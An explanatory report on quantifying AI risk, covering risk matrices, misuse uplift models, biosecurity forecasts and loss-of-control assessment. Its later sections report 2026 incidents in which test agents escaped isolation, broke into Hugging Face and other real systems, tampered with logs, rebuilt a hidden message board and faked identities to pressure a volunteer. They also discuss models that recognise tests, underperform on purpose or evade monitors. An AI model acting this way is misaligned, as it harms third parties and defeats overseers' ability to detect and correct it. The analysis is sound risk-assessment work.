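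Combining two words in a matrix adds another problem, which Louis Anthony Cox, a critic of DHS's terrorism model, analysed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Suppose that in a matrix, a probability above 50% counts as high, and so does damage above €500 million. A hazard is "low" if neither is high and "medium" if one is.

| Hazard | Chance per year | Damage | Rating | Expected damage per year |
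|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | €400 million | Low | €160 million |
| B | 60% | €100 million | Medium | €60 million |

The matrix ranks B above A, although A's expected damage is nearly three times as large. Cox showed that a matrix can rank hazards less accurately than random ranking would when the more damaging hazards tend to be rarer. Catastrophes usually fit this pattern. A wide bottom band also hides the most important differences, since a developer could honestly describe both a 1 in 20 chance and a 1 in 20 million chance as "unlikely" with "high" impact.

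Numbers can also mislead readers, and there are legitimate reasons to leave them out. Touzet and colleagues describe SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding. Its officials accept only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and test results, so they do not certify a submarine on the basis of a probabilistic assessment, which nobody can verify. But SUBSAFE uses hull tests in place of probabilities, rather than adjectives, and AI developers have no equivalent test for loss of control.

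A stronger argument for words is that a board or regulator may treat any number as a measurement, as NASA's managers treated theirs. An assessor may also be able to defend a ranking, such as that a new model is more dangerous than the last one, but not a probability for either. Stating the ranking in words is then more honest than inventing two probabilities. If the assessor has some idea of the probability, a wide numerical range is usually better than a word. A range of "between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million" reflects great ignorance, but readers will understand it in the same way and can see that the upper end may be unacceptable.

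### Acting before the evidence arrives

The dispute over how to estimate these risks is part of a larger one about whether governments should act on them yet. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written for some 30 governments by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this problem an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a danger may arrive before they have prepared for it.

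Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, warned in 2024 against basing policy on estimated probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argued that forecasters have no similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so their figures are guesses, even though they look precise. A government that restricts AI because of such a figure imposes real costs to avoid a harm of unknown likelihood. They preferred policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk proved negligible. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a related objection that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules with a firmer empirical basis.

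Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to this view in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agreed that evidence should guide policy, but objected to requiring a lot of it before any regulation. Companies control access to their models and decide which findings to publish, so a high standard of proof benefits those that reveal little. They compared this with the tobacco industry's decades of calls for more research. They listed 15 regulatory goals that would help produce evidence, including independent assessments and incident reports.

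The two sides disagree less about such measures than about restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against banning a model on the basis of an expert survey that gave a 5% chance of disaster. It is much weaker against requiring a company to report a break-in by its own model, which is worth knowing about whatever the chance of extinction. Casper and colleagues are right that regulators who wait are also making a decision, and are treating missing evidence as if it showed no risk. But this argument does not show how strict a rule should be, and justifying a burdensome restriction still requires some estimate of what it would prevent.

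SB 53 takes the approach that the two sides come closest to agreeing on, but it may produce evidence too slowly. Illinois does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2029, and by then developers will probably have replaced most of the models it describes. If the laws required developers to report near misses, regulators would get more data and get it sooner.

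## AI misuse: estimating attacks that have not happened

The EU Code asks developers to estimate how likely people are to cause serious harm with their models, but the worst of these attacks have not happened yet. In October 2026 Stephen Casper, one of the researchers who had argued for gathering evidence early, said there had been no major biological or chemical incident of this kind so far, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*

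Analysts usually use past attacks to estimate the risk without AI, then estimate how much AI changes that risk, which they call uplift. AI could bring in more attackers, let each one attack more often, make attacks more likely to succeed, or make successful attacks more harmful. This approach suits common crimes such as ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. It does not work for a kind of attack that has never happened, because the estimate from past attacks is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero.

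### Six steps from a test score to a damage estimate

The most detailed version comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes it in six steps. Analysts first choose which attacks to model. They combine types of attacker, target and method into hundreds of possibilities, then keep a few that are plausible, common in the past or likely to become easier with AI.

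In the second step they break each attack into four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack has several stages, so its chance of success is the chances of completing each stage multiplied together. If criminals have a 25% chance of getting into a company's network, then a 50% chance of reaching the important machines, and then a 40% chance of locking them, their overall chance of success is 5%.

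The third step is to estimate what each factor would be without AI, using crime statistics and past cases. A specialist then reviews the figures. To check that one reviewer was paying attention, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent him. He objected to all three, although he might still have missed smaller errors.

In the fourth step, the analysts choose a measure of what an AI model can do. They mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because these cost little to run and work on any model. In the fifth step, experts translate benchmark results into risk. For example, an analyst might ask how likely a criminal group would be to write a certain kind of malicious software if the group had a model that could solve a given task but nothing harder. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth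 lies within that range.

Finally, a computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. The result is a range of possible annual damage.

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each attack small companies 20 times a year, that 5% of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs $400,000. Experts then estimate each factor with AI:

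| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 37% |
| Damage per success | $400,000 | $500,000 | 1.25 | 17% |
| Expected damage per year | $40 million | $144 million | 3.6 | 100% |

The total more than triples, although no single factor doubles. The last column shows each factor's share of the increase, calculated in proportion to the logarithm of its multiplier, as SaferAI does. The breakdown can also guide defenders. If the chance of success rose only because AI made it easier to get into the network (40% instead of 25%), companies would know to strengthen their defenses at that stage.

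### When the factors depend on each other

The factors will probably rise together, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is also likely to be good at hiding it. Suppose each of the four factors is equally likely to double or stay the same. If the factors are independent, damage increases about fivefold on average (1.5⁴), with a 1 in 16 chance of a sixteenfold increase. If either all four double or none does, the average increase is 8.5-fold, and the chance of a sixteenfold increase is one half. As with emergency pumps, wrongly assuming independence leads analysts to underestimate the chance of the worst outcome most of all.

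SaferAI's models leave out how attackers and companies react to a higher success rate. If it attracted new groups in proportion, the table would have 160 groups instead of 120, and the damage would be $192 million. If companies instead improved their defences until the success rate fell back to 5%, the damage from 120 groups would be $90 million.

The method does capture some of the dependence. All the estimates assume a model with a stated level of ability, and each run of the simulation takes every factor from the same expert, so if that expert expects AI to help a great deal, every factor in the run reflects that view. But the method leaves out any route to a successful attack that nobody has listed. Analysts normally add a "leak" term for such routes. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which is the same error as treating an untested solvent as harmless.

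### Nine cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It measured AI's ability with two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. It estimated the damage without AI, with the best models of late 2025, and with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

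Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited to a Delphi study agreed to take part. The panel covered only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small companies. Even so, each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, discuss them with the others and revise them. Some answers were careless. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same figure for every level of AI ability.

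For the other eight attacks, SaferAI used simulated experts. It asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for estimates from the perspectives of five fictional experts with different professional backgrounds. One human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware case to compare them with people. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply, so if all three quantities were 70% lower, their product would be 37 times lower. In the full model, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

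Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts' estimates were closer to the truth. The human average lay above the middle half of the panel's distribution because a few very high values pulled it up, much as one expert raised the average in Livermore's earthquake study. The simulated experts' weakness was that they sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable model. Their uncertainty also showed no clear pattern as AI improved, whereas the human experts became less certain about abilities that no model had yet shown.

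With the best models of late 2025, the estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine cases. The exceptions were ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, but the two decreases also came partly from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI calculates the mean as

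(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose an attack without AI most likely costs $2 million, with limits of $1 million and $33 million, giving a mean of $7 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely cost with AI to $2.5 million but sets the limits at $1 million and $7 million, the mean falls to $3 million. The estimated risk therefore falls by more than half even though the most likely cost has risen.

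The same problem affects some of the study's comparisons. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause of the change in any of the nine cases. This result may be correct, but the simulated experts tended to give low figures for this kind of quantity.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which defences to strengthen first. That is reasonable for the ransomware case, which had a human panel, and more doubtful for comparisons that rest only on simulated experts. The figures for "current" AI are also dated. Casper described models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as "very superhumanly good" at persistent cyberattacks. The study's estimates for its hypothetical model may therefore now be the relevant ones, and its human experts were least certain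 about those.

### A network built around a threshold

SaferAI combines its estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events affect which others and each event has a probability that depends on the events affecting it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), AI policy researcher Krystal Jackson and her colleagues propose using such networks to turn thresholds described in words into probabilities and to decide whether a risk has crossed them. They expect the first networks to be small and to answer narrow questions.

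*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two proposals. SaferAI follows a particular attack stage by stage and estimates the damage. Jackson's network represents the wider system, including defences, and gives the probability that the threat exceeds a threshold. Crossing that threshold could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

One advantage of a network is that it can account for an unreliable test. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model can guide a certain attack. Its test detects the ability 80% of the time when the ability is there, and wrongly reports it 10% of the time when it is not. The model fails the test. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

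(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 9%

Suppose a test finds that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but there is still about a 1 in 10 chance that the model has it. If the yearly chance of a successful attack is 1 in 100 with the ability and 1 in 10,000 without it, the overall chance is about 1 in 1,000. A developer who took the test result at face value would report 1 in 10,000. Murray and colleagues expect this kind of error to dominate for future models, because it would lower every estimate at once if testers failed to bring out a model's full ability or the model deliberately underperformed.

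Bayesian networks become harder to build as events have more causes. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and an event with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of these probabilities. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

### A forecast and a trial in biology

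Too few biological attacks have happened to calculate a baseline, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate one. In 2025 it published forecasts from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting other events. They estimated the yearly chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, whether by accident or on purpose. The institute then asked how their answers would change if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, and how much two safeguards would help: companies keeping such models private and protecting them against misuse, and DNA suppliers being required to screen their orders and customers.

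| Condition | Median expert's estimate per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI matches top virologists, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

On these figures AI adds 1.2 percentage points a year, and the safeguards remove all but 0.1 of them. History cannot confirm any of the three. If there has been no such epidemic in 80 years, the zero-event bound is 3.7% a year, well above them all. (If the 1977 flu came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, there may already have been one.)

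Tests soon checked one part of the forecast. The typical expert did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by the spring of 2025. The experts had badly underestimated the speed of AI progress on the only question with a known answer. They could still be right about epidemics, which also depend on how many people want to cause one. One of the safeguards also looks hard to achieve. Casper says that models anyone can download trail the best private ones by only about six months, and that users routinely remove these models' protections.

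Solving problems on paper is also different from doing laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helped novices in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people attempted tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic material. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole process, compared with 6.6% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

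Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by more than three quarters or nearly tripling it. A developer might report this as "no uplift" and enter a multiplier of 1, which would hide this uncertainty. The trial would have needed about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase.

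The trial still rules out very large effects. If these models had made novices ten times as likely to finish, about 50 people in the AI group should have finished. The separate tasks provide more information because success was more common in them. The AI group did better on four of the five. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

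An analyst can put that whole interval into a risk model. If the interval is treated as a log-normal distribution, there is a 15% chance that AI made people less successful, a 13% chance that it at least doubled their success and about a 1% chance that it tripled it. The average multiplier is about 1.5. If an attack required three such tasks and AI improved the chance of success at each by a factor of 1.4, the chance of completing all three would rise 2.7-fold, which is within the range the main result allows.

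These figures apply only to novices using mid-2025 models, and newer models may help more. They also cover only one of SaferAI's factors, the chance of success.

### Pricing disasters that nobody has seen

SaferAI's scenarios mostly resemble attacks that have happened before. To add other kinds of scenario, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, who price risks, then estimate how likely and costly each would be. The two groups would repeat the exercise regularly, each learning from the other's work.

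Terrorism insurance offers a precedent for estimating attacks that have not happened. Since 2002 the US government has promised to share insurers' losses from major terrorist attacks, and the Treasury collects information from the insurers. In its 2024 request, the Treasury asked each insurer to estimate its losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The Treasury specified the wind direction and the area affected, and insurers had to estimate losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

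Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that have not occurred, and those people have observed. Writing scenarios moves events from unimagined to imagined. An event can also go straight from unimagined to observed, as the magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima did.

Suppose there are 20 kinds of catastrophe, each of which happens once in 500 years on average. Two have occurred, and scenario writers have thought of eight more. Even if underwriters price every listed event perfectly, their total will depend on how much of the list they use:

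| Events that the underwriters count | Estimated rate of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Observed | 1 in 250 years |
| Observed and imagined | 1 in 50 years |
| All 20, including the ten that nobody has imagined | 1 in 25 years |

The scenarios make the estimate five times as high, but it is still only half the real rate. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category would cover the rest if anyone could quantify it.

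The proposal also aims to restrain exaggerated fears. An underwriter cannot examine a vague warning that AI could cause a disaster, but can examine a detailed story and may find that it depends on a very unlikely stage. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that the writers and the underwriters should work independently. This makes sense because psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler version of it, even though adding details cannot make a story more likely, and the person who wrote the story may be the easiest to convince.

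The terrorism exercise is a weaker precedent for estimating probabilities than for estimating damage. The Treasury asks insurers what the bomb in its Atlanta scenario would cost them, but not how likely it is. The cost is easier to estimate because insurers know what buildings are worth and how many people work in them. To estimate the probability, underwriters would face the same lack of data as everybody else. They would also have to decide whether each scenario represents only the attack it describes or similar attacks elsewhere too. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of such a bomb in one of 50 equally likely cities, the chance for Atlanta is 1 in 50,000, and an underwriter who priced only the Atlanta attack would miss 98% of the risk.

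Even without probabilities, damage estimates would help a government decide how much to spend on preparation and who should pay for the losses. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, August 2026) urged the federal government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

### Checking a model without a catastrophe

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts, who raised doubts about every part of this work. Several doubts concerned the benchmarks, which measure ability rather than risk. Developers can also train a model to do well on a known test, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. SaferAI links ability to harm by having experts judge what a score means in practice. Jackson and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on such opinion and favour better evidence, such as tests on realistic simulated computer networks.

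The participants also worried about using language models as experts, because the models supplying the estimates are the same kind of system as those being assessed. If a model underestimates what AI can do, it may do so both when it is being assessed and when it is supplying the estimates. SaferAI defends the method because human experts are scarce and slow, and the simulated experts closely matched them on probabilities. The human and simulated experts disagreed on other quantities, and this defence does not cover those.

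Another objection is that a list of scenarios can give only a lower bound on the total risk, because it always leaves something out. The workshop paper accepts this but argues that a lower bound is enough for some purposes, such as comparing defences. If the risk from the listed attacks alone exceeds a regulator's limit, that can also justify refusing to approve a model, since the missing attacks would only add to the total. But a total below the limit does not show that the model is safe to release.

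The total is a lower bound only if the listed estimates are not too high, and some of SaferAI's may be. Its models assume that attackers have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders do not improve. These assumptions raise the total while the missing scenarios lower it, so we can't be certain that it is a lower bound.

The hardest problem is the lack of actual catastrophes to compare the estimates with. Jackson and colleagues suggest several partial checks. Analysts can vary each input to see which ones change the answer, then collect better data on those. They can test parts of a model separately, as engineers test a reactor's pumps. They can also build several models with different assumptions. If all the models rank the same defence first, a government can reasonably choose it even when the models' damage estimates differ.

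But models that use the same benchmarks and few experts can share mistakes, as the safety arguments for colliders could. The workshop paper cites weather forecasting, where combining models gives better forecasts than any simple collection of them. However, forecasters see the weather every day, so they can weight their models by past accuracy.

Cybercrime comes closest to providing that kind of feedback. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions for trials of AI assistance before the results are known. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, criminal groups will carry out many more ransomware attacks in which they both steal and lock a victim's data. They expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. It would be hard to tell how much of the increase AI had caused, because criminal methods are changing at the same time as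 AI, but if no increase appeared, that would be strong evidence against the model. Biological attacks don't happen often enough to test predictions this way, so researchers can check only individual steps, as Hong and colleagues did.

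## AI loss of control: near misses, developers' reports and conflicting forecasts

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Analysts cannot model it by counting criminal groups and past attacks, as they can with AI misuse, and it has never caused a catastrophe. But in the summer of 2026, two AI developers and a British government institute each disclosed that AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) had attacked or tried to deceive real people and organisations that nobody had told them to target.

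These incidents are the closest thing to accident data for this risk. Developers still rate it mostly in words rather than numbers. Published forecasts of an AI catastrophe range from 0.01% to 25%, though much of that spread comes from people answering different questions.

### What happened in 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into part of OpenAI's research network. They were looking for ways to pass their tests. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity. Of the 898 test tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that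 agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that there were about 1,200 agents and that they also tried to tamper with logs.

The news led Anthropic to search its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. One model continued its attack after its written reasoning had identified the target as real. Another returned to the conclusion that everything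 was simulated. The newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's goals and its developer's intentions).

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

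These counts do not give a single accident rate. Anthropic's count of six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while AISI's 10 in 122 is about 1 in 12, nearly 2,000 times as frequent. Anthropic counted only successful intrusions, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI's agents had open internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt suggested that the task had no permitted solution. Rates also differed between models, with Anthropic's Mythos 5 acting out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The runs were not independent either, because later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left for them.

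### Clean months in a changing system

The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that AI agents are safe. Two years without one would put an upper bound of 11.7% on the monthly risk, if that risk were constant. This is the same weak bound that 24 successful flights gave for the Shuttle. Constant risk is also a less plausible assumption for AI, because NASA flew much the same vehicle each time, while AI developers replace their models every few months, give agents more access and run more of them.

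If the risk doubles every six months, starting from one unit in the first half-year, the two clean years carried 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units and the next year will carry 16 + 32 = 48, more than three times as much. With a constant risk, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 67% chance of getting through a third year after two clean ones. With the doubling, the chance is 15/(15 + 48), or 24%. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, because the formula assumes no prior knowledge of the risk, but the drop shows how quickly a past record becomes less informative when the risk is growing.

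In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi similarly argues that the lack of a big disaster only modestly offsets the rise in risk, because capabilities are improving faster than alignment methods. The risk could also fall. OpenAI tightened its controls after July, and if the new ones work, the record from before the change overstates the current danger. In both cases, developers have since changed the systems that the record covers.

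### What else would have had to go wrong

An assessor can treat the July attack as a precursor, as the NRC does with near misses at reactors. The agents' restraint and the barriers around them failed, and detection failed for nearly ten weeks. For a catastrophe to follow, the agents would also have had to pursue a goal that lasted beyond the test, keep going after staff tried to stop them, and reach systems they could use to do harm on a huge scale.

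There is some evidence about how long agents can go unnoticed:

| Where | First known act | Discovery | How staff found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 May | 19 July | Security alert |
| Anthropic | April | 24 July | Search of old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | General security monitoring |

The date for OpenAI is generous, because although a team there had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May, the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Outsiders were no more reliable at noticing incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach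 had noticed nothing.

Once people knew what was happening, they could stop it. AISI, for example, ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. Closing off a particular route worked less well. OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped out the message board, but by 8 July the agents had built another by a different method.

An assessor could estimate the chance that an attack goes unnoticed by staging mock attacks and counting how many the monitors miss. Anthropic already runs tests, such as SHADE-Arena, that measure how well a model can act without a monitor noticing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the July attack. OpenAI had not applied the same level of safeguards in the test, so this claim is a reconstruction. Detecting one known attack in hindsight is also weak evidence that the guardrails would detect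 the next one.

It is much harder to estimate the probability that agents would pursue a lasting goal of their own. Anthropic saw no sign of such a goal in its six runs, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to complete their task. At OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and information that might help the group. That is a step towards a lasting goal, but nobody knows how to derive a probability from it.

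Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why the reactor method transfers only in part. Engineers can divide a power system into parts with known failure rates, such as generators and breakers, but nobody can divide a neural network that way. Unlike a valve, an AI system can also discover and exploit failures that its assessors never listed. OpenAI's agents, for example, replaced their message board within days. They also shared what they found, so the 1,200 agents were far from being 1,200 independent trials.

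A precursor programme also needs someone to record incidents. METR has documented 44 in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically, and wants independent researchers with broad access to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited outside investigators to events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the warning signs from May and June.

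Public logs cannot make up for this. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, covers breaches that might have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not searched its old runs and published what it found.

### Bands that span a factor of ten

Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors estimate quantities that nobody can measure by choosing a band, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", instead of a single figure. Assessors start from features of the AI system, such as its abilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms to the features that could cause them. They then pick one band for likelihood and another for severity, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results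 into a report card.

Three steps separated the July attack from a catastrophe. If an assessor put the chance of each between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all three would be between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Those happen to be the NRC's thresholds for a precursor and a significant precursor. With a range this wide, nobody could tell whether the attack was barely worth recording or one of the most serious near misses.

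If the errors are independent, the full range is too wide, because the true values are unlikely to lie at the same end of all three bands. If every value in a band is also equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the product has a 90% chance of falling between about 1 in 210,000 and 1 in 4,700. But a single fact, such as the AI being very good at deception, could put all three steps at the top of their bands, and the chance would then be close to 1 in 1,000.

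The severity band widens the result further. If there were two such near misses a year and a catastrophe would kill between 1 million and 10 million people, the expected toll would be between 2 and 20,000 deaths a year. That range is too wide for deciding whether to ban a model, but it may be enough for deciding whether to spend money on isolating test computers properly, because even two expected deaths a year would justify some spending.

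Assessors also need to be careful when adding up bands. If a system has ten separate routes to disaster, each with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year, the total probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. A report card that showed only the band for each route would make the system look ten times safer than the assessor believed it was.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic grades this risk in words. Its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 called it "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report published with the model, rated it very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described it as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", an earlier Anthropic model. In September, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 rated it "low".

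The Opus 5 grade covers "significantly harmful outcomes" that a model's misaligned actions substantially enable, but Anthropic gave no probability or time period for it. The change from "very low" to "low" could therefore mean a 50% increase in risk or a tenfold one.

Anthropic based the Opus 5 grade mostly on comparisons with its other models. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had already graded very low. It did better than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on most measures of alignment, and was worse than Mythos Preview at acting unnoticed. Anthropic's internal monitoring found it trying to bypass restrictions or access a service without authorization in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, about as often as Mythos 5. Anthropic did not think such occasional actions reflected significant risk, because the model was trying to complete a user's task and not pursuing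 a goal of its own.

Comparisons are often easier to defend than absolute estimates, as Gryphon found with flu strains, but small errors can build up over a series of comparisons. If each of five successive models were 20% riskier than the last and the tests were too coarse to detect the difference, Anthropic could truthfully report no detectable increase each time, yet the fifth model would be about two and a half times as risky as the starting point.

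A comparison also depends on what people know about the older model. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on 24 July, the day it identified its three breaches and four days before AISI's alert. Mythos 5 had caused one of those breaches and was responsible for 17 of AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions. A rate of rule-breaking "comparable to that of Mythos 5" became less reassuring after those discoveries. Knowing that a model breaks rules only to finish its task is not very reassuring either, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test.

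*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* raises a related objection to an earlier card. It praises the card's thoroughness and does not claim that the model is unsafe, but it finds that some of the card's reassuring conclusions rest on tests that the card's own results had put in doubt.

### Safety cases, and models that recognise a test

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides the conclusion into separately supported claims, so that critics can challenge specific ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) takes roughly this approach to sabotage. One claim is about what to expect before testing, given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. Another is that tests of the model found no dangerous, coherent goals. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic added that the model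 was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence, and cited the company's monitoring and security controls. OpenAI made its own proposal for safety cases in September 2026.

The format makes gaps easier to find, but it does not supply missing evidence. Claims about training, like those about how aircraft software is developed, describe a process and cannot give a failure rate. As with the colliders, the chance that the argument is flawed may be larger than the risk that would remain if it were sound. A model that was better at deception than its developer realised could hide its goals during tests and avoid the monitors afterwards. This would defeat two layers of the argument that appear separate.

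The claim about tests is weakest if the model can recognise a test and behave differently in one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model would act harmfully in real use. Its tests catch 90% of such models if they do not recognise the test, and none if they do. Harmless models always pass. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a model which passed is harmful depends on how often a harmful one would recognise the test:

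| Chance that a harmful model recognises the test | Chance that the tests catch it | Chance that a model is harmful after passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 45% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 9% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% |

Passing the tests reduces the estimated risk by a factor of nine at the top of the table, but provides no evidence at the bottom.

Anthropic found that Opus 5 showed elevated awareness of being tested, though less than some other recent models. To counter this, it mainly made the tests realistic, using its own code and situations from real work in which a model would have had a good opportunity to undermine the company. Anthropic thought the awareness was unlikely to have significantly weakened its conclusions. That may be right, but a developer cannot fully check it with more tests of the same kind, because a model could recognise those too.

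Models can behave worse when they wrongly believe they are in a test, which complicates the usual worry that they behave better when they recognise one. In one of the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that what it was about to do would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and did it. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that their actions were real. Until somebody can, it is unclear how far such incidents predict what the same models would do in ordinary work.

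### Four forecasts of different things

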